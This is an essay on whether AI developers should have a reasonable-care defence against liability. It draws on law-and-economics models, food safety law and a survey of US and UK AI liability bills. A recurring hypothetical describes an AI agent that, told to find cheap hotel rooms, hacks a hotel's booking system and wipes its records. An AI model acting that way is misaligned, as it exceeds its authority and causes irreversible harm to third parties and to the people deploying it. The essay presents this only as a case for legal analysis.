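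The fraud offence, in force since 1 September 2025, copies this design for large organisations, defined as those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. Parliament thus spared small firms the cost of writing procedures. Complex fraud cases usually take years to reach court, so in December 2026 it is too early to judge the offence by its convictions.

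Ohio's law is closer to what some people propose for AI, because it protects companies from compensation claims. When customers sue over data stolen by hackers, the company has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US government's standards agency. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, is narrower because it protects a complying company only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant.

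The effect of state safe harbour laws would be hard to measure, even though their different start dates resemble a natural experiment. A company that sells throughout the country can still face claims under the law of other states, so a safe harbour in Ohio changes its risk only a little. Breach counts are also misleading, because a company that improves its monitoring will discover breaches it would previously have missed. Spending on security is easier to measure, but a company can spend a lot on documents that match the framework without stopping many hackers.

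### Small aircraft after 1994

The General Aviation Revitalization Act provided a much cleaner test. It stopped most lawsuits against the manufacturers of small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old, without requiring manufacturers to show that they had been careful. Aircraft reached that age at different times.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared accidents before and after aircraft reached the age at which the manufacturer's liability ended. Accidents fell by about 14% after that point, whereas they should have risen if liability had been keeping these aircraft safe.

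Helland and Tabarrok argue that owners and pilots took more care themselves once they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. They flew a little less, avoided some night flights, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Accidents without mechanical failure, which pilots have more power to prevent, fell notably.

This is good evidence that reducing a manufacturer's liability can reduce accidents. But it is little evidence of whether manufacturers became less careful, because the aircraft in the study were already 18 years old and their manufacturers could not design them better. Any effect on new designs would be harder to see, since manufacturers still faced lawsuits for the first 18 years of each aircraft's life.

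It also depended on victims who could protect themselves. A pilot can stay on the ground in bad weather, but a person whose house the aircraft hits cannot protect themselves. Congress recognised this difference by exempting claims for people who were not on board from the 18-year limit. A diner is more like the person in the house, because they cannot see salmonella in their food.

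## What does economic theory predict when reasonable care excuses a company?

In theory, a company that can afford to compensate everyone it harms takes the right amount of care under strict liability. A due diligence defence works equally well only if courts demand the right precautions. If a company cannot afford full compensation, the defence may make it more careful than strict liability would.

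Economists have mostly studied compensation rather than prosecution, so most of the calculations below assume that the defence also covers victims' claims, which it does not in food law. If courts always know how careful a company was, such a defence has the same effect as a negligence rule.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. It assumes that companies care only about their own expected costs, that courts make no mistakes and that lawsuits cost nothing to run. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $10m counts as $1m. If x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the harm, the best level of care is the one that minimises

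x + p(x)L

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system whose failure would cost other people $10m, and it can choose between three levels of testing.

| Testing before release | Cost of testing | Chance of failure | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Standard | $0.2m | 4% | $0.4m | $0.6m |
| Deeper | $0.35m | 2% | $0.2m | $0.55m |

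Deeper testing is best because it costs $0.15m more than standard testing and prevents another $0.2m of harm. Under strict liability with no excuse, the company pays for the testing and the harm, so its costs are the totals in the last column and it chooses deeper testing.

Now suppose that standard testing is enough for a due diligence defence. A company that does it pays $0.2m and owes its victims nothing. Deeper testing would cost $0.35m and give it no further legal protection, so the company stops at standard testing and leaves victims with $0.4m of expected loss. The total cost is only $0.05m higher than under strict liability, so the main effect of the defence is to move the cost of accidents from the company to the people it harms.

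If reasonable care requires deeper testing, the company's costs are $1.0m with no testing, $0.6m with standard testing and $0.35m with deeper testing. It again chooses deeper testing, but victims bear the remaining $0.2m.

A standard that is too high does less damage in this example. The company will meet any standard that costs less than $0.55m, because that is what it would cost to test deeply and pay for the failures instead. If a court demanded $0.5m of testing, the company would do it, even if the extra tests were not worth their cost. If the court demanded $0.7m, the company would give up the defence and go back to deeper testing.

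The British requirement to take "all" reasonable precautions points to the higher bar, since a precaution that costs $0.15m and prevents $0.2m of harm looks reasonable. A court that judged reasonableness by the industry's usual practice would require only standard testing.

### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose instead that the company has only $3m to lose and is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court may order. A failure can cost it at most $3m, so under strict liability its expected costs are $0.30m with no testing, $0.32m with standard testing and $0.41m with deeper testing. It therefore does no testing, which is the worst choice for everyone else.

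A defence that requires standard testing persuades the company to test, because spending $0.20m removes a $0.30m risk. A defence that requires deeper testing does not, because the $0.35m cost is more than the company stands to lose by being careless. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why a standard worth meeting has an advantage over strict liability. Proper care removes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

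Victims as a group may also do better under the reachable defence. Under strict liability they suffer $1.0m of expected harm and recover $0.3m, a net loss of $0.7m. With the defence they recover nothing, but their expected harm is only $0.4m.

The same arithmetic gives the choices of richer and poorer companies.

| What the company has to lose | Strict liability, no excuse | Defence set at standard testing | Defence set at deeper testing |
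|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $2m | None | None | None |
| $2m to $3.33m | None | Standard | None |
| $3.33m to $3.75m | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| $3.75m to $7.5m | Standard | Standard | Deeper |
| More than $7.5m | Deeper | Standard | Deeper |

The easy defence produces more testing than strict liability only for companies with between $2m and $3.33m to lose, and it produces less for the richest. The demanding defence never produces less testing than strict liability, but it makes no difference for companies with under $3.33m to lose. A single standard for every company therefore either reduces testing by the richest or fails to increase it among companies with less to lose. British courts partly avoid this problem by expecting less of small businesses, as when the Divisional Court distinguished Boots from a village shop.

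These results assume that care takes effort rather than money. If the company pays for its tests out of the $3m, it has less left to lose, and standard testing under strict liability costs it $0.312m instead of $0.32m. It still chooses not to test, but by a smaller margin. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care costs money, a judgment-proof party may take more care under strict liability than under negligence. So the advantage of the defence depends on the details of the case as well as on how few assets the company has.

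Even the largest AI developers could be judgment-proof after a catastrophe, meaning unable to pay the full damages. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer worth $5bn whose system might cause $200bn of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10m and cut the risk from 2% to 1%, advanced measures cost $50m and cut it to 0.5%, and comprehensive measures cost $200m and cut it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive measures.

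The figures support this for the advanced measures but not for the comprehensive ones. With basic measures, the developer spends $10m and has a 1% chance of losing $5bn, for an expected cost of $60m. It would therefore spend $50m on the advanced measures to escape that liability, but not $200m on the comprehensive ones. The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, with an expected total cost of $400m against $1.05bn for the advanced ones. But if a court required them, the developer would take only the basic measures, unless its managers cared about more than its money.

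Under food law, a company must compensate the people it harms however careful it was, but it can avoid a fine by showing that it took reasonable care. In the example, this works well for a company that can pay, because compensation alone makes it test deeply. The company with $3m would lose everything it has to compensation, so a fine for the same failure, or a defence against that fine, makes no difference to it. A fine could still influence it if inspectors caught the breach before anyone was hurt, as they did with Tesco's out-of-date food. The threat of prison could too, and Shavell's 1986 paper mentions criminal penalties as a remedy for people with too little money to lose.

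*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways lawmakers can also deal with the lack of money directly. Suppose the $3m company must insure itself for the full $10m. An insurer that can check the company's testing will charge about $1.0m, $0.4m or $0.2m, depending on how much the company does, so the company tests deeply. An insurer that cannot check has to charge the same price regardless, so testing saves the company nothing and it does none.

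In the example, strict liability would work if companies had to hold at least $7.5m in assets. However, this rule would shut out smaller companies that could easily pay the $0.55m a careful release costs on average, but not the $10m bill for a failure.

### How much a company releases

A company's activity level is how much of a risky activity it undertakes, as distinct from how carefully it does it. Suppose a solvent company could release one more system, which would earn $0.45m before the costs of testing and accidents. Under strict liability, the release would cost the company at least $0.55m, so it would not go ahead. If deeper testing excuses the company from liability, the release costs it only $0.35m. It goes ahead and gains $0.1m, while other people lose $0.2m on average. Although the company was careful, the release does more harm than good.

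Shavell gives the example of taxis. If careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares do not include the cost of accidents, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise and people take fewer rides.

Customers are in a different position from strangers. Shavell uses the example of restaurants that escape liability by keeping their kitchens clean, though some risk of food poisoning remains. Diners who know the risk will treat it as part of the price and eat out the right amount, but those who underestimate it will eat out too often. Under strict liability the menu price includes the risk, so diners' beliefs about it do not matter, provided that money can make up for the harm, which it cannot do for a death. A business that buys an AI system might likewise weigh the risk of failure, but a stranger whose bank account the system empties has no chance to do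 so.

Strict liability does not always give better incentives. If victims can reduce accidents by doing less of an activity, full compensation weakens their reason to do so. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentive. Pilots of old aircraft flew a little less once the manufacturers' liability ended, which fits this result.

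Strict liability also fails to restrain companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The $3m company would release the extra system untested, because doing so earns it $0.45m and costs it $0.30m, even though the expected harm is $1.0m. If standard testing gave it a defence, it would still release the system, but the expected harm would fall to $0.4m.

Some scholars think that a negligence standard misses the most important decision about AI, which is whether to release a system at all. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania judgment that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply works best for extremely dangerous systems. A court is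 unlikely to call a carefully tested release careless just because its cost to society exceeds its benefit by $0.1m, and many such losses could add up. Under the British wording, judges would have to decide whether keeping a product off the market counts as one of the "reasonable precautions".

### Mistakes, missing evidence and care that courts cannot see

The standard model assumes that companies know what the law requires. Craswell and Calfee point out in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, that companies rarely do. Uncertainty can make a company take more or less care than the rule intends.

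Suppose courts accept standard testing only half the time, always accept deeper testing, and never excuse a company that did none. A company able to pay damages would expect total costs of $0.40m with standard testing and $0.35m with deeper testing, so it would choose deeper testing. This uncertainty produces a better result than a clear rule that accepted standard testing. But if courts excused untested releases more than 80% of the time, the company would do no testing, because its expected liability would be less than the $0.2m cost of the standard tests.

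An unreliable defence can still lead a poor company to test. The $3m company will do standard testing if the chance that a court will accept it as reasonable care is more than about one in six, again assuming that courts never excuse companies that did no testing.

Missing evidence matters more, and a due diligence defence can handle it better than negligence. Suppose the evidence about care is inconclusive in 60% of cases. Under negligence, victims can then prove carelessness in only 40% of the failures that careless companies cause. The $3m company would expect to pay $0.12m if it did no testing and $0.20m if it did standard testing, so it would do none. A due diligence defence reverses the burden of proof, so the company would lose whenever the evidence was unclear. It would then expect to pay $0.30m without testing and about $0.27m with standard testing, so it would test. The $0.27m includes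 the cases in which it had tested but could not prove it. The reversed burden also gives the company a reason to keep records.

Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer standards and will accept less favourable rules in exchange. An AI company might therefore prefer a demanding safe harbour to a vaguer defence that is easier to meet.

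Some kinds of care leave little evidence. Suppose that after the deeper tests, engineers could study the results closely for another $0.05m and cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by $0.1m, so a solvent company under strict liability would pay for it. Under a defence that depends on deeper testing, the company would skip this study if courts could see that it had run the tests but not how closely anyone had studied the results.

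*Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether companies' internal compliance systems work, so a rule that rewards such systems encourages largely cosmetic ones. British law requires due diligence as well as precautions in an attempt to prevent this. The requirement works only when a court can find out what staff actually did, as in the Croydon knife case, where the nearly empty refusals book revealed the shop's lack of diligence.

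### Rewarding companies that police themselves

The analysis so far has considered only how precautions prevent harm. Some precautions also make it easier for the authorities to discover the harm that still happens. A bank that records its traders' phone calls deters fraud, but it also creates evidence that prosecutors can use against the bank if fraud takes place.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show that strict liability may therefore discourage a company from checking on its own staff. In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one in five of these offences. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences. If the fine for each detected offence is F, the company expects to pay

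without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

Monitoring reduces the number of offences but raises the company's expected fines. A higher fine adds to that increase, so no fine, however large, will persuade the company to monitor.

If the law excuses a company that monitors properly, the problem disappears, but the company pays nothing for the three offences that remain. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed rule, under which a company that monitors pays a reduced fine. This fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that on average the company pays for all the harm.

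Suppose each offence causes $1m of harm and monitoring costs $0.5m. The reduced fine is then $1m divided by one half, or $2m.

| Fine for each detected offence | Company's cost without monitoring | Company's cost with monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m for every company | $2.0m | $3.5m | No monitoring, $5m of harm |
| $2m, but nothing if it monitors | $2.0m | $0.5m | Monitoring, $3m of harm, no fines |
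| $4m, cut to $2m if it monitors | $4.0m | $3.5m | Monitoring, $3m of harm, $3m of fines |

British food law achieves something similar because even a diligent company owes compensation. Unlike the larger fine, compensation does not make up for undetected cases, so the company pays for all the harm only if every victim can trace the illness to its food.

A reasonable care defence can also make a company's threat to monitor its staff more believable. Under strict liability, a company can save money by not monitoring staff who already believe it does. Employees may guess this and ignore the threat. A company that needs proof of monitoring for its defence has a reason to do it.

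Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they think the basic structure also suits accidents where strict liability applies. They think strict liability is usually better at encouraging measures that simply prevent harm, because the company knows more than a court about which of them work. Their argument therefore doesn't support an excuse for every kind of precaution. By this reasoning, an AI company that watches for dangerous uses of its system and reports them has the best claim to lighter treatment.

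### Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan makes a related argument about AI developers. A developer that looks for dangers in its own models may find evidence that helps victims prove that a model harmed them. The same evidence may show that the developer knew of the danger, which in the United States can lead to punitive damages. The developer can point to its research as proof of care, but a self-interested company may still decide it is safer not to look, or at least not to publish what it finds.

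Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but US regulators can require some of them, such as car and chemical manufacturers, to report or test for hazards. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. The consequences may also be worse with AI, because much of the expertise needed to understand the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them.

Replacing negligence with strict liability would only partly solve the problem, according to Ramakrishnan. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages and could lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Under strict liability, a developer could even benefit from making harm harder to trace. Logs may record what criminals do with a model on the developer's own servers, but if they use a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, victims may never be able to prove which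 model it was. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier release without a good reason might at least be liable for that choice.

In British food law, the easier defence for retailers in section 21(3) fails if the seller had any reason to suspect the offence, so a company might conclude that a warning sign is worse than no information.

A small extension of the model shows when this would happen. Suppose one in ten AI systems that pass standard testing has a hidden flaw that makes it fail 40% of the time, and the others never fail. The overall failure rate is still 4%. The company can run an investigation that always finds the flaw for $0.05m, and repairing it costs $1m. On average, investigating every system and repairing the flawed ones would cost $0.15m per system and prevent $0.4m of harm.

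Suppose the law excuses any company that did standard testing and had no reason to suspect a flaw. If the company does not investigate further, it pays nothing beyond its standard tests. If it investigates, it has to repair any flaw it finds or lose its defence, and it pays an average of $0.15m more. It therefore does not investigate. Under strict liability with no excuse, not investigating would cost it $0.4m, so it would investigate.

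Removing the words "reason to suspect" would not solve this. A company would still gain nothing from investigating, and one that happened to learn of the flaw could release the system anyway and keep its defence.

A better reply is to make investigation one of the precautions that the defence requires. A company that did not investigate would then have no defence and would face the $0.4m, so it would spend the $0.15m. British food law already does much of this. The general defence requires all reasonable precautions, and a retailer using section 21(3) must have made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on its supplier's. The crayon importer Raysun had told its manufacturer to report only bad results, and the court did not accept the manufacturer's silence as evidence of safety. A company benefits from ignorance mainly under section 21(4), which requires no checks, and Parliament barred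 manufacturers, importers and sellers of own-brand food from using that defence.

This reply works only if the court knows which investigations a reasonable company would have made. The tests for melons and crayons are familiar. For a new AI model, the most valuable research may look for dangers that nobody has described yet, and a court could hardly blame a company for omitting it. A company that does the research anyway may lose its defence because of what it finds, while a competitor that did not look keeps its defence.

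Lawmakers could reduce this penalty by letting a company keep its defence if it promptly reports and corrects what it finds. They could also stop victims and prosecutors from using the company's research against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of this protection for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman are sceptical of it, partly because keeping an audit secret makes it harder to punish the employees responsible. Secrecy would be even less suitable for AI if the main aim were for others to learn about the risks.

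Neither strict liability nor a defence that requires investigation helps much when victims cannot prove what harmed them. If only 30% could do so in the example, the company's expected cost of not investigating would fall from $0.4m to $0.12m, less than the $0.15m cost of investigating and repairing. The company would therefore not investigate under either rule.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone and failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ independent experts to look for such risks. Triple damages would raise the cost of not looking to $0.36m in the example, which would be enough to make looking worthwhile. But they would not influence a company that a single claim could bankrupt. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone can remove the incentive not to know, and prefers regulation that requires developers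 to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking that they do.

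## Which AI laws and bills excuse a company that took reasonable care?

None of the main American and British laws and bills on AI liability copies the food defence. Some would hold a developer liable however careful it was. Others require the victim or the prosecutor to prove carelessness, or protect companies that follow a published framework. Most are still proposals, and the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

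The table runs from rules under which care is no excuse to rules that protect a company if it meets set conditions. The last row, California's AB 316, concerns a different excuse.

| Law or bill | Status | Penalties or compensation? | Who must prove what about care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Compensation | Nobody; care is no excuse |
| New Jersey A5607 | Bill in committee | Compensation, with penalties for breaking specific requirements | Nobody, in injury claims |
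| Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes | No force unless a state adopts it | Both | Nobody; care is no excuse |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Bill | Compensation | The victim proves carelessness, but only in negligence claims |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Bill, October 2026 | Both | The prosecutor or victim proves that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (US Senate) | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Not settled | Not settled |
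| English negligence law | In force | Compensation | The victim proves carelessness |
| New Jersey A5090 | Bill in committee | Penalties | The company proves reasonable efforts |
| Texas's 2025 AI act | In force since January 2026 | Penalties | The law presumes care, and the state must rebut this |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Replaced in 2026 before it took effect | Penalties | The company proves compliance, and the state may rebut the presumption of care |
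| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Proposal | Compensation | The company proves that its model was certified |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Bill | Compensation | The company proves that it published the required documents |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposal, 2026 | Compensation | The company proves that it published its safety reports |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Compensation | As under the ordinary law |

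Suppose a travel company buys an AI agent from a developer that tested it thoroughly. Told to find cheap rooms, the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system and wipes its records. The hotel, which had no dealings with either company, loses $2m.

### Bills that make care irrelevant

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026) adds in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. The hotel, as a third party, would have to prove that the agent wiped its records, but the developer's test results would not matter.

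The text is only a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 has got further. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would require chatbot providers to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. The bill also covers businesses that offer a chatbot somebody else developed. If a pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, the customer could sue without showing that anyone had been careless. The hotel could not rely on this requirement, which protects users, because it never used the agent.

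A5607 would reach this result by classifying chatbots as consumer products. AI companies usually call them services, platforms or tools. The classification matters in American law because strict liability generally applies to defective products, while a customer harmed by a poor service usually has to prove negligence.

Users could recover their actual losses, legal fees and court costs. A company that broke the bill's specific requirements, such as its limits on keeping and selling chat logs, could face a separate civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Assembly's public safety committee approved the bill by five votes to one on 19 October 2026 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. The bill still needs approval from the full Assembly, the state Senate and the governor. It is based on the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that the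 Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wrote with two consumer and children's organisations.

The third proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), concerns only very large disasters. It is a model bill dated July 2026, with a blank for the name of the state. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of these:

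- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1bn of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid

The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, although this figure is in brackets so that a state can change it. Deaths and injuries count toward the bill's casualty threshold whether they happen in one event or add up over twelve months. If a model recommended the wrong drug doses in 30 hospitals and four patients died in each, the 120 deaths together would pass the threshold, even though no single hospital had a catastrophe.

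The hotel's $2m loss is far below the threshold, so the hotel would have to rely on ordinary law, which the bill leaves in place. The families of 99 people killed by one model would have to do the same. The threshold keeps the strictest rule away from routine accidents, but it also means that one more death can decide whether a developer's care matters. The institute's companion model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), lists factors for deciding whether an advanced AI model is defective.

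The bill on catastrophes declares advanced AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American courts put blasting with explosives. Its stated reason is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. If careful companies will still sometimes cause a disaster, someone has to bear the loss, and the bill places it on those who profit from the activity. This answers the objection to strict liability that a careful company has done all anyone can ask.

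Victims could sue any advanced developer that had contributed to the model. The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5m per violation, with no cap for damage to critical infrastructure. The bill does not excuse careful developers from these penalties, so it is harsher than British food law. But compensation would provide most of the deterrent, because a single $5m penalty is only 0.5% of the smallest property loss that the bill covers.

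### Bills under which care decides some claims

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, mixes negligence with strict liability. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four kinds of claim against a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The first two fail unless the claimant proves the developer was careless. A warranty claim depends on whether the product lived up to the developer's promise. In a strict liability claim, the claimant has to prove the defect, but American courts normally ignore how careful the seller was.

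In the hotel case, the developer's thorough testing would be a good answer to a claim of negligent design, but a much weaker answer to a claim that the agent was defective. The bill would also help the hotel prove a defect in the AI model. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, notes that a court could infer a design defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and this one was not due solely to other causes. The hotel could argue that a sound booking agent does not break into other companies' computers.

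A claimant could also succeed by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define. A court might decide whether a design was unreasonable only after hearing how carefully the developer had chosen it, so evidence of care could affect even a claim in which it is supposed to be irrelevant.

The bill does not prescribe particular steps for developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, so courts would judge a developer's precautions after the harm, as British courts do in food cases. The attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims could all sue. The committee's longer summary, *Section by Section*, says the act would apply to every lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm or the conduct that caused it came earlier. This could help existing victims, but it could not affect how careful companies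 had been before the act passed. Developers that had kept no records of old tests would be at a disadvantage.

#### A hacking offence for AI agents

Existing American law might not punish anyone for the break-in at the hotel. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

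Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act in early October 2026 to close this gap. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Murphy said executives might go to prison.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's conditions for liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, such as the travel company, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute.

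The second condition for developers would often be easy to prove, because a model that is good at writing software is often good at finding its weaknesses. The words "should have known" also cover a company that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer did not take reasonable care, whereas the food defence requires the company to prove that it was careful. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, where the evidence proved the company careful in twenty and careless in twenty, a food-style offence would lead to eighty convictions and the bill's offence to at most twenty.

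The hotel would face a similar difficulty if it sued under the bill. It would only have to show that the developer's safeguards were probably poor, but the evidence would be in the developer's files. A careful developer would avoid both punishment and having to pay compensation under the bill, whereas a diligent food business can still have to pay compensation.

#### Two duties of care

In September 2026 Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators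 had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

A duty of care usually means that a careful company has done what the law requires, even if a disaster follows. But much would depend on details the senators had not made public. If only a regulator could enforce the duty, a breach would lead to penalties but not compensation. If victims could also sue, Congress would have to decide whether they must prove the developer was careless or the developer must prove it was careful.

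The draft would also override state AI laws. This could displace the New Jersey bills and Texas's act before courts had much experience with them. It might block ordinary negligence claims over AI too, depending on how broadly Congress defined the state laws it overrode.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes an earlier Senate proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026. The draft would give both developers and deployers a duty, based on product liability, to prevent foreseeable harm. Unlike the later proposal, it would override some state rules on AI but let states give people more protection. A developer covered by such a law could still face a stricter rule in New Jersey.

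### English negligence law

Britain has no statute on liability for AI in general. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that English private law can deal with AI harms using ordinary principles. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that build or use it.

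A company that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, and the claimant has to prove a lack of care. The main exception is strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which may not cover standalone software.

The hotel would have a poor chance in England. It would need to know how the developer had tested the agent, and the developer had tested it well. English courts also seldom award negligence damages for a stranger's purely financial loss. If the judge put the lost bookings in that category, the hotel could lose even if the developer had been careless.

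The taskforce's statement does not bind judges, but it may influence them. The High Court followed the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks. Unless Parliament intervenes, English law on AI harm is therefore likely to develop case by case, as the law on reasonable precautions did for food and toys.

### Why the White House prefers liability to new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump went further, suggesting that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. The administration has also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies.

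They argue that if a company expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to find risks and test for them before release, without waiting for officials to write rules that may soon be out of date. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes much the same argument, and adds that lawsuits under existing laws are one of the main ways to get redress while Congress moves slowly.

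Bessent's recommendation to Congress sounded like strict liability, but existing law does not quite provide that. A victim often has to prove negligence, and it is uncertain how far strict product liability covers AI models. Under existing law, a careful developer will therefore often pay nothing, and a careless one may too if the victim cannot get evidence of the negligence.

Eastland also reports that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage done by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be. Food businesses have decades of decisions about crayons, crisps and washing powder to consult, while AI developers have almost nothing comparable. As the previous section showed, uncertainty can make a company more or less careful, depending on how likely courts are to excuse the company. Victims may also be reluctant to pay for the first few lawsuits, though these would settle the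 law for everyone else.

The administration has relied on lawsuits, but its AI task force also warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify what would happen if they failed to do so. Some Republicans want to go further. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of the party and the White House. But his bill fits Bessent's general idea because it relies on courts to punish developers after an incident and does not require a government licence before release.

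### Defences against penalties

Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is the closest to the food defence. It was introduced in May 2026 and was still in committee in November. It would impose a penalty of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences involving children. Giella reports that it provides a defence for companies that made reasonable efforts to prevent violations. "Reasonable efforts" is probably easier to meet than "all reasonable precautions", since a company could make reasonable efforts and still omit a cheap and useful test.

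If New Jersey passed both bills, its AI law would work much like British food law. Reasonable efforts would protect a company from A5090's penalties, but an injured chatbot user could still claim compensation under A5607 however careful the company had been.

Texas is more lenient. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, bans a short list of uses, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so victims cannot sue under it. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation. After that, a court can impose a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot fix.

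The act presumes that a company used reasonable care, so the state has to prove otherwise. It also protects a company if somebody else used its system for a banned purpose, or if the company discovers a violation through feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) or an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework, such as the generative AI guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

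This last defence rewards companies for looking for problems, which is useful because, as Ramakrishnan argued, liability can discourage them from doing so. However, the Texas defences add little protection, because a company that builds a biased hiring tool through carelessness did not intend to discriminate and so falls outside the ban anyway. A British shop needs its defence because selling the wrong fish is an offence even if it was an honest mistake. A law that requires intent would also miss the hotel's case, since neither the developer nor the travel company meant the agent to do anything harmful.

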